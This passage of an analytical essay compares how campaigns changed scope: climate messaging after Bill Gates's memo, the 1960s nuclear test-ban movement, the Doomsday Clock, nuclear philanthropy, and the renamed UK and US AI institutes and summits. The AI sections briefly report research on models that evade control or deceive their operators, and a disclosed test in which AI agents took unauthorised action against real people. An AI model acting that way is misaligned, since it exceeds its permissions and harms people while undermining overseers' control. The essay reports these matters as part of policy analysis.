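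### Bill Gates's memo

In *Three tough truths about climate* (2025), a memo published shortly before COP30, Bill Gates called climate change serious but rejected the "doomsday view" that it would destroy civilisation. He thought this view made people focus too much on near-term emissions goals and diverted money from better ways to improve lives in a warming world. He asked governments to judge climate spending by its effect on human welfare, and not to fund it by cutting health and development aid.

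Gates still supported mitigation, and he wanted more innovation to eliminate the "Green Premium", the extra cost of choosing a clean product over a polluting one. He also had a stake in both sides of the argument, because he had invested at least $2 billion in climate technology since 2015, according to Trellis (2025), and his foundation works on health in poor countries.

Pielke, who had co-written the 2007 commentary, welcomed the memo as "climate realism". The climate scholar Mike Hulme agreed that the risk was real but not existential, and that broader goals for human welfare were a better frame than global temperature. Evidence on gloomy messages also partly supports Gates, since one such message reduced backing for climate policy among people who were not already convinced.

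Other experts objected to the choice that Gates seemed to offer. The climate scientist Michael Mann said Gates had it backwards, because nothing threatened developing countries more than climate change. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist, replied in *How to Measure Climate Progress* that ending reliance on fossil fuels was the best way to increase prosperity. Others warned that playing down emissions would help polluters avoid responsibility. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Health care saves lives now, while emissions cuts mostly prevent later harm, and they can't prevent much if governments keep postponing their targets.

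Gates had told the Associated Press that people who think climate change is unimportant would not agree with the memo (PBS, *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*). But President Trump, who calls climate change a hoax, celebrated the memo as an admission that Gates had been wrong. UnHerd (2025), a British commentary site, presented it as a retreat from climate alarmism. Opponents of climate policy could use its criticism of doomsday views and ignore its request for more clean technology. This reaction is closer to what environmentalists feared in the 1990s than anything in the experiments, but it doesn't show that the memo changed any policy.

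The following year, Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that developed countries' public pledges for the next few years came to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. The total could still rise, because Germany, France and Japan had not yet announced new plans. Experts blamed conflict, tight budgets and the rise of the far right. The United States had withdrawn from international climate efforts, and many European governments had cut their aid budgets. Gates had worried that climate spending would take money from health and development, but here climate pledges and aid budgets were shrinking together, so a smaller climate budget doesn't automatically leave more money for health.

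The two aims competed in the negotiations at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The hosts proposed a pact without clear references to reducing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments also failed to decide on a $120 billion target for adaptation. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, blamed the EU for insisting on a reference to fossil fuels. They reported that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on adaptation money. Despite the pact's collapse, governments agreed on separate texts about national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund, according to Chatterjee and Kung, but reached no consensus on the work programme for cutting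 emissions.

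## What happens after a near-term goal is won: nuclear weapons campaigns

Environmentalists feared that relief from the effects of climate change would make people less interested in tackling what causes it. Relief from fallout may have weakened the campaign against nuclear weapons in a similar way in the 1960s. Much of the campaign's support came from people worried about radioactive fallout from bomb tests, which was already getting into their food. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop the kinds of test that caused it. Within a few years the mass movement had almost disappeared, though both superpowers were still building better weapons.

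### Fallout and the test ban

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive material that wind and rain can carry for thousands of miles. In 1954 American tests spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and in 1959 strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk (Paul Boyer, *From Activism to Apathy*, 1984).

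Strontium-90, which is found in debris from nuclear bombs, collects in growing bones and teeth because the body absorbs it much as it absorbs calcium. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and found that strontium-90 levels had risen as testing increased. Anyone could understand this finding, including the many parents who could not judge a theory of nuclear strategy.

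Linus Pauling, Barry Commoner and other scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began campaigning in 1957. One of its advertisements showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl, captioned "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Speakers at its 1960 rally in New York ranged from the Republican Alf Landon to the socialist Norman Thomas. On 1 November 1961, about 50,000 women in 60 American cities joined a one-day strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*.

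Most of these groups wanted much more than uncontaminated milk. The women's slogan was "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race". But pacifists could support a test ban as a first step towards disarmament, and parents could support it to protect their children's health. Similarly, different groups now back some of the same demands on AI for different reasons.

People feared nuclear war as well as fallout. In 1961 President Kennedy urged Americans to build shelters, and the government handed out 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. This makes it hard to tell how much of the movement's strength came from fear of fallout, the near-term harm, and how much from fear of war. But fear of war didn't always help the campaign. Boyer notes that public opposition to testing fell when tension with the Soviet Union rose, and grew again when it eased.

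The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed it in August 1963, and it took effect that October.

### What the treaty left alone

The treaty did what worried parents had wanted. France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the open air, but the countries that had caused most of the fallout stopped. They continued testing underground, which the treaty allowed. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That comparison is a little unfair, because the United States had paused testing for almost three of the five earlier years. Still, the treaty plainly did not slow the development of weapons. By the 1970s the United States had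 missiles that could each send up to sixteen warheads to separate targets. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

The movement, meanwhile, fell apart. The table puts its decline beside the events that might explain it.

| Date | Nuclear campaign and public concern | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 64% of Americans name war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem | Temporary halt to testing |
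| Spring 1962 | About 200,000 people march in 13 countries | |
| October 1962 | | Cuban missile crisis |
| Autumn 1963 | Test ban takes effect | US–Soviet relations improve |
| 1964 | Student Peace Union disbands after 25 delegates attend its convention; marchers reach half a million in 20 countries | |
| 1965 | 16% name war as the most urgent problem | Major US escalation in Vietnam |
| 1969 | 2% name nuclear war among the top problems; SANE drops "Nuclear" from its name | 63% name Vietnam |

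### Did the treaty cause the decline?

In the United States, some of the decline came too early for the Vietnam War to be the main cause. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that Americans had already turned to other things. He attributed this to the end of the Cuban crisis, friendlier relations with the Soviet Union, and the treaty.

Boyer gives two reasons why the treaty might have had this effect. It looked like progress, so people thought the danger was shrinking. It also made the bomb less visible. Underground tests didn't contaminate milk as atmospheric tests had, and film-makers and novelists soon lost interest too. The campaign had used fallout to make nuclear war feel real, and when the fallout stopped, it had nothing comparable to use.

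But he also lists causes that had little to do with the treaty. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders. The theory of deterrence, which holds that neither side will attack if both are sure of retaliation, made large arsenals seem safe. The peace movement then turned its attention to Vietnam. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters.

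The movement also had internal problems before the treaty. In 1960 a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, and its board responded by banning them. Several directors resigned and the student branch broke away. Many young activists went on to the New Left, a radical movement that focused more on poverty, civil rights and Vietnam. Its organisers found that residents of poor neighbourhoods were much more concerned about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

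The marches are the best evidence against blaming the treaty alone for the movement's decline. If the treaty had satisfied everyone, they should have shrunk immediately, but the number of marchers more than doubled between 1962 and 1964, according to the figures in the table from Wittner's *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998). Wittner puts more weight on the politics and culture of the late 1960s. His shorter account in Peace Magazine, *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, includes the treaty among the causes, along with exhaustion after a decade of campaigning.

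The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements generally grow around demands simple enough for a placard and shrink once governments seem to be dealing with the problem, even if they haven't solved it. A campaign against missile defences led to a 1972 treaty limiting them. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s faded after President Reagan softened his language and returned to arms talks.

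This is suggestive, but governments are most likely to make concessions when a movement is at its strongest, and a movement at its peak will probably shrink soon whatever the government does. A fairer test would compare movements that won something with equally large ones that won nothing. On the evidence available, the treaty probably sped up the American decline by removing the harm people could see, but it would be wrong to say it destroyed the movement by itself.

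Campaigners may still have been right to accept the treaty. Boyer was writing in 1984, when arsenals were still growing. Wittner argues in IPPNW's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) that the treaty and its successors helped cut the world's stock of nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500. But the cuts began more than twenty years after the test ban, following another wave of protest and a change of leadership in Moscow, so it is unclear how much the treaty itself contributed. Meyer thinks arms control has shielded the arms race from protest, but also that nobody could disarm without the negotiators and inspection methods it produced.

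### From deterrence to victims

A later campaign also drew attention to the harm nuclear weapons do to people, but it asked for much more. In 2010 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats that debate about nuclear weapons should consider human beings, not only military doctrine. Later that year the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of using them. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014.

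The new frame changed who could take part. Whether deterrence works is a question for strategists with access to secret plans, and by the 1960s, as Boyer describes, a small group of them dominated the debate. Participants in the humanitarian conferences discussed what would happen if deterrence failed, which doctors and relief workers could answer. The Red Cross concluded that nobody could adequately help the survivors. Countries without nuclear weapons also had good reason to care, since fallout and food shortages would cross their borders.

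The frame combined catastrophe with harm that had already happened. People who lived near test sites could describe their own injuries. Karina Lester, whose father was blinded by British tests in Australia in 1953, told Democracy Now! in December 2026 that "we are still feeling those impacts today".

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans making, possessing or using the weapons under any circumstances. It also gives members two duties towards people and places that nuclear weapons have already harmed:

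- A member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims of nuclear use or testing in its territory, and help them take part in social and economic life.
- It must take steps to clean up contaminated land under its control.

Other members that are able to help must do so. The weakness is that these duties fall first on the country where the victims live. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them in Kiribati. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have joined the treaty, but Russia, Britain and the United States have not.

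Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese disarmament campaigner, counted 75 full members of the treaty in September 2026 and 25 states that had signed but not ratified it. By December the combined total had reached 101, more than half the world's countries, according to Democracy Now! None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them. The NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, had also stayed out.

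The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Member states agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They also adopted a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). So the argument about deterrence had returned, this time among states that mostly agreed with one another.

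The humanitarian frame clearly helped to build a broad coalition, but the coalition's breadth is a poor measure of what the frame achieved. Nearly all the members had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining required little of them. Three nuclear powers agreed to the test ban because it required little of them too, since they could move their tests underground. The prohibition treaty would require nuclear powers to give up the weapons themselves, and none has agreed. Supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable. That may happen, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

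### Physicians and the Doomsday Clock

Some nuclear organisations kept going by taking on other problems. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), which campaigned against testing in the early 1960s, added environmental health in the early 1990s, as the Cold War was ending. It now works on climate change too, but still has a nuclear abolition programme with its own director, according to its website. PSR seems to have widened its work, whereas SANE came closer to replacing its nuclear work when it turned to Vietnam. But having a programme and a director doesn't show how PSR divides its money or staff, so it is unclear how the added issues have affected its nuclear work.

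The Doomsday Clock is a better-known example. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created it in 1947 to show how close humanity was to nuclear catastrophe, represented by midnight. In January 2007 the *Bulletin* moved the clock from seven to five minutes before midnight, and for the first time gave climate change as one of the reasons. *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007) describes the announcement.

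Rachel Bronson, then the *Bulletin*'s president, defended the change in an article for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute (2023). In 1947 only nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, so nobody had to decide whether the Clock measured nuclear danger or the danger from human technology in general. By 2007 these were no longer the same, and the board chose the broader measure. The *Bulletin* had also been publishing warnings about the climate for decades. Bronson admitted that the decision remained one of its most controversial and had confused some people.

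The Doomsday Clock causes confusion because it has only one reading for both nuclear and climate danger. In 2007 the board cited both North Korea's nuclear test and climate change, and outsiders could not tell how much of the two-minute move was due to each. If nuclear danger fell and climate danger rose by the same amount, the Clock would not move. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* similarly criticized the Clock for presenting two separate arguments as one.

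The physicist Lawrence Krauss sat on the *Bulletin*'s board in 2007 and explained the Clock's move to reporters, including Brumfiel (2007), in *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*. In 2023 he took the other side and called for the Clock's retirement because the threats were "different in kind". He wrote that nuclear weapons could end civilisation in a day, while greenhouse gases could not. The Spectator, which quoted him, went further and accused the *Bulletin* of left-wing politics. Some peace activists worry instead that the Clock is losing its founders' purpose, as a 2025 article in Common Dreams argued.

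The list of threats behind the Clock has kept growing. When the *Bulletin* set the Clock at 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025, its reasons included pandemics and the military use of AI, according to SEJ's *'Doomsday Clock' Moves Closer To Midnight Amid Threats Like Climate Change*. A year later it moved the Clock closer again. These announcements still make news around the world, so the Clock has kept its audience despite the longer list. It is unclear whether that audience learns anything about nuclear risk. A survey could find out by asking people what they think the Clock measures.

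### Money after MacArthur

Campaigners and researchers who still work on nuclear risk depend heavily on a few foundations. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) put private funding at about $47 million a year, around $15 million of it from the MacArthur Foundation, and US government spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion a year.

In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final round of about $30 million, and its last grants programme ended in 2024. A review had concluded that the programme would not reach its ambitious goals in time, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. MacArthur left because success was too far off, unlike the supporters who left the mass movement of the 1960s after a partial success.

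MacArthur's departure explains only part of the fall in funding. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from a database that foundations use to track peace and security grants.

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
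| 2021 | 27.2 |

Funding fell by about two thirds between 2018 and 2021, so the decline apparently began before MacArthur stopped making grants. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because a large multi-year grant can inflate a single year's total and the database may not yet include recent grants.

Other donors have replaced part of the money. Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year. In April 2025 Longview, the Carnegie Corporation and two other donors started a joint fund with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, roughly a third of what MacArthur used to give, and the donors might have spent some of it on nuclear work anyway. Nearly 500 applicants competed for the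 fund's first open round of grants, and 12 shared $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026).

Meanwhile, the danger was growing. Toma, who was arguing for more funding, listed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's expanding arsenal among the reasons to worry more about nuclear war, and predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives a more mixed picture. Of the ten established organisations that received flexible support in the final round, nearly half had found some replacement money, but most still doubted that they could carry on as before.

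The evaluation, based on 62 interviews, also found that the field had no shared identity. Most of the established organisations focused on arms control and disarmament, while smaller, newer ones worked mainly on climate change and diversity. The evaluation concluded that the field had not engaged the public in building political power for its policies, as SANE and Women Strike for Peace had done sixty years earlier.

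MacArthur had tried to connect nuclear security with climate change. It spent $3.1 million of its final grants on the security risks of building more nuclear power stations to cut emissions. The five organisations involved got people who promote nuclear energy talking to people who worry about weapons, but the two groups still distrusted each other. Many environmental funders remained opposed to nuclear power, and few donors wanted to pay for work connecting the two issues.

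## How public AI institutes and summits changed their scope

The governments that took up severe AI risk in 2023 have mostly kept working on it, though under different names, whereas the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security altogether. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name that June. While the institutes narrowed or relabelled their mandates, the international summits started with severe risk and widened to economic growth, jobs and access to technology.

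### Britain drops bias from the mandate

The British institute began with a broad remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for its early tests of advanced AI:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons
- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems
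- loss of control, including systems that deceive their operators or copy themselves

Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he presented it as a way to protect national security, fight crime and give people enough confidence in AI to use it. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, starting with AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also said that its work "won't change".

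Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always" had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also said the institute would still study dangers from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

Kyle's "always" doesn't fit the founding paper, which made discrimination one of the first things to test for. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director at the end of 2025, described a shift to a "more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). On paper, then, the government narrowed the mandate, but it also added fraud and child abuse images, which are near-term harms too. It replaced the near-term harms that AI ethics researchers study with ones that police and security agencies handle.

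American pressure may have played a part, since the announcement came days after a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, had urged governments to worry less about AI safety. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle made similar remarks. But Britain also had its own reasons, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start.

The change strained relations with people who work on present harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now (2025), an American research group, objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and warned that frontier AI models could themselves threaten national security if the armed forces relied on them.

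The government has also weakened Kyle's assurance that his department would look after bias. In July 2026 it announced that it was scrapping the department and moving AI policy to the Cabinet Office, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. Other ministries may have taken over the work on bias, but the move shows that it is risky for one body to drop a subject because another covers it.

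### What the British institute published

The AI Security Institute's publications show how much its research changed along with its name. *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 blog posts from the year before the name change and 72 from the 20 months after. The table sorts some of these posts by title and summary, so its counts are approximate.

| Main subject of the post | February 2024 to February 2025 | February 2025 to October 2026 |
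|---|---|---|
| Models that evade control or act against their users' or developers' wishes | 1 | 16 |
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| How AI influences people | 1 | 4 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| All posts, including other subjects | 25 | 72 |

The institute had promised to test for discrimination, the last subject in the table, but had published no post about it before Kyle removed it from the mandate. The institute had done some work on society. It had a research director for societal impacts, and *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, listed "impacts on society" among the things it tested. But for ethics researchers, the change in mandate mostly withdrew a promise of future work rather than ending an existing programme.

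The institute also kept studying how AI affects people. In October 2025, a minister's list of its subjects included cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, crime and autonomous systems, but not society, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Two months later, the institute published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, with over 76,000 participants. It has since studied flattery by chatbots and run a pilot on whether AI makes workers more productive.

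Work on loss of control grew most, from about 4% of posts to 22%. This contradicts reports at the time that the institute would turn from the risks of AI to cybersecurity and crime (for example, Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*). The new name probably didn't cause the growth, because models also became much better at acting on their own. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

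Blog posts leave out some papers and any secret work, but staff numbers also point to growth. The AI Safety Institute had taken on 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By July 2026 the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, who may include engineers as well as researchers. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025.

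The budget changed less at first, and the security label brought no immediate increase. The government gave the taskforce that preceded the institute an initial £100 million in 2023, which was not an annual budget. In April 2025 the science department allocated £66 million for the coming year and called it "continued investment" (DSIT, 2025). That October it planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025).

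A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, that would raise its annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. By then Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and the institute had reported its own incident, so it is hard to attribute the increase to a name chosen 20 months before.

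The same package included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and £165 million for a biosecurity programme that will use AI to detect biological threats. The biosecurity money could also help with ordinary outbreaks, as some American biodefence spending did. So the government was funding near-term concerns, but mostly outside the institute.

A wider mandate might not have helped the people who wanted one, because the institute is not a regulator and has no say over what companies release. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that its testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). In 2024 Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, looked forward to government plans to put it on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it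 more power and independence.

### The American institute

The US government gave a different reason for its change. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk reported. Kyle, by contrast, had used security to justify testing AI.

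CAISI nevertheless kept much of the old security work. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He did not list bias or loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for both, but "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for loss of control, because the aim is to prevent it before anyone can fully demonstrate it.

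CAISI also gained the political tasks of looking for foreign influence in AI systems made by America's adversaries and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and became the industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

Few figures on CAISI's resources are public. Congress provided up to $10 million for the old institute in fiscal 2024, far less than Britain spent, and Lutnick gave no new budget or staff numbers. CAISI's activities are better evidence of continuity. In 2024 the old institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to test AI for dangers to national security. CAISI kept the taskforce, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S.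 AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Joint tests with Britain also continued. In late 2024 the two institutes tested two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American ones at cyberattacks. Testing a Chinese model fits CAISI's new interest in foreign systems, but three tests are too few to establish a trend, and the British blog doesn't record everything CAISI does.

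In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is fair for the testing but less true of the diplomacy, because a body that must resist foreign regulation is an uncertain partner for governments that want common rules.

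Unlike the nanotechnology field, neither institute replaced its original concern. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack helps assess both the current risk of crime and the risk of a future catastrophe.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits changed more than the institutes did. The table compares the main government declaration from each one. None of them is legally binding.

| Summit | Risks and harms | Benefits | Who signed |
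|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Health, education, science, clean energy | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
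| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, effects on work, energy use, false information | Development, innovation, public-interest AI | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security and trust, as one of seven themes | Growth, science, skills, access to computing | More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China |

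The Bletchley summit was broader in scope than its reputation suggests. Its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but also called for work on fairness, bias and privacy. The summit was distinctive in the priority it gave to the most capable models.

At the Seoul summit, governments made that priority more concrete by agreeing that advanced models should not have certain dangerous abilities unless developers had taken suitable precautions. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure severe risks. They also pledged not to develop or release a model in extreme cases where they could not reduce its risks enough, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

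France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the agenda to other subjects. The declaration covered inclusion and sustainability and did not repeat the warning about catastrophe. Britain refused to sign, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and said too little about national security. The United States did not sign either, after Vance told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. India then held the AI Impact Summit, which focused on how AI could help development. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

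Supporters of the wider agenda can point to the number of signatures. A country with no advanced AI company has little to contribute to discussions of testing advanced models, but it has plenty at stake in jobs and access to computing. The humanitarian frame gave countries without nuclear weapons a similar reason to take part in disarmament.

However, the number of signatures exaggerates this effect. Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting, so its total could never have been very high, and later hosts invited many more governments. Signing also became easier as the texts required less. The wider agenda did not always strengthen the coalition. At Paris it gained dozens of countries but lost the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which had started the series.

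People who worry about severe risk thought the summits lost too much by changing their scope. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The best evidence for this view is that the Paris declaration contained no thresholds for when a model's abilities become too dangerous without further safeguards. Governments had agreed at Seoul to work out these thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that Britain was working on them with other countries and companies.

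But much of the technical work continued outside the leaders' meetings. Governments at the Bletchley summit had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and new editions came out before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The government institutes also formed a network to compare their testing methods. The network too dropped "safety" from its title, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but its members met to discuss testing shortly before the New Delhi summit and again in Seoul in July 2026.

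The wider agenda therefore seems to have set back political decisions at the summits more than research. Scientists can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability without a summit, but they can't decide for governments how much of it to allow. Governments might not have agreed on thresholds even if the agenda had stayed narrow. The Trump administration, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit, was hostile to new AI rules regardless of the summit's topic.

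### The White House accord

Severe risk returned to the top of the political agenda in autumn 2026. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee at each company to review the results.

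The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, though its text reads "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei, who signed it, said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, and used the occasion to back the rapid building of data centres despite local opposition (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

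The accord's use of outside auditors is an advance on Seoul, where companies mainly promised to publish and follow their own policies. But the accord is narrower in membership, with six signatories, all American, compared with Seoul's sixteen. Its main steps concern who checks a company rather than which harms matter most, so an auditor could in principle look for biased decisions as well as signs that a model is escaping control. The companies' choice of auditors and standards will probably determine which harms are checked.

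### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something more ambitious on 30 November. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
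- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham presented this mainly as a response to catastrophic risk. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). This warning about loss of control is much starker than one would expect from a body that had narrowed its work to crime and cyberattacks.

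Burnham also pointed to a harm that had already happened, a recent attack on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. He said the speed of the attack suggested that AI had helped. The attack gave people a concrete reason to care about AI security, much as strontium-90 in milk once gave people a reason to care about nuclear testing.

The compact covers human control, which is the safety community's main concern, along with disclosure and the kind of beneficial use that New Delhi promoted. It leaves out most of what the ethics community studies, including discrimination, privacy and working conditions. Incident reporting is the most likely area for cooperation, and campaigners from both communities already ask for it. How useful it is to each will depend on what counts as an incident. For example, a rule that covers only dangerous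 behaviour by advanced models would not apply when a welfare agency wrongly cuts off payments because of biased software.

Agreement will be difficult because the G20 works by consensus and its members include China and the United States, which has told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign rules. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both countries' support. To get it, negotiators may have to weaken the provisions on disclosure and outside checks and keep the promise of AI for science and medicine, which requires the least from governments.

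Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute still has no legal power to make companies follow them.

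## Whether the two AI communities compete for money

Private donors now give far more to reduce catastrophic AI risk than the £100 million a year that Britain may soon spend on its AI Security Institute. Someone who studies biased software may think these donations would do more good in their own field. The claim that the two communities compete is stronger, because it means that some of the money would have gone to present harms if donors had not become worried about catastrophe.

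### Two growing pies

Krakovna's 2018 article on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, rejected the claim that the two kinds of work compete for money, people or media attention.

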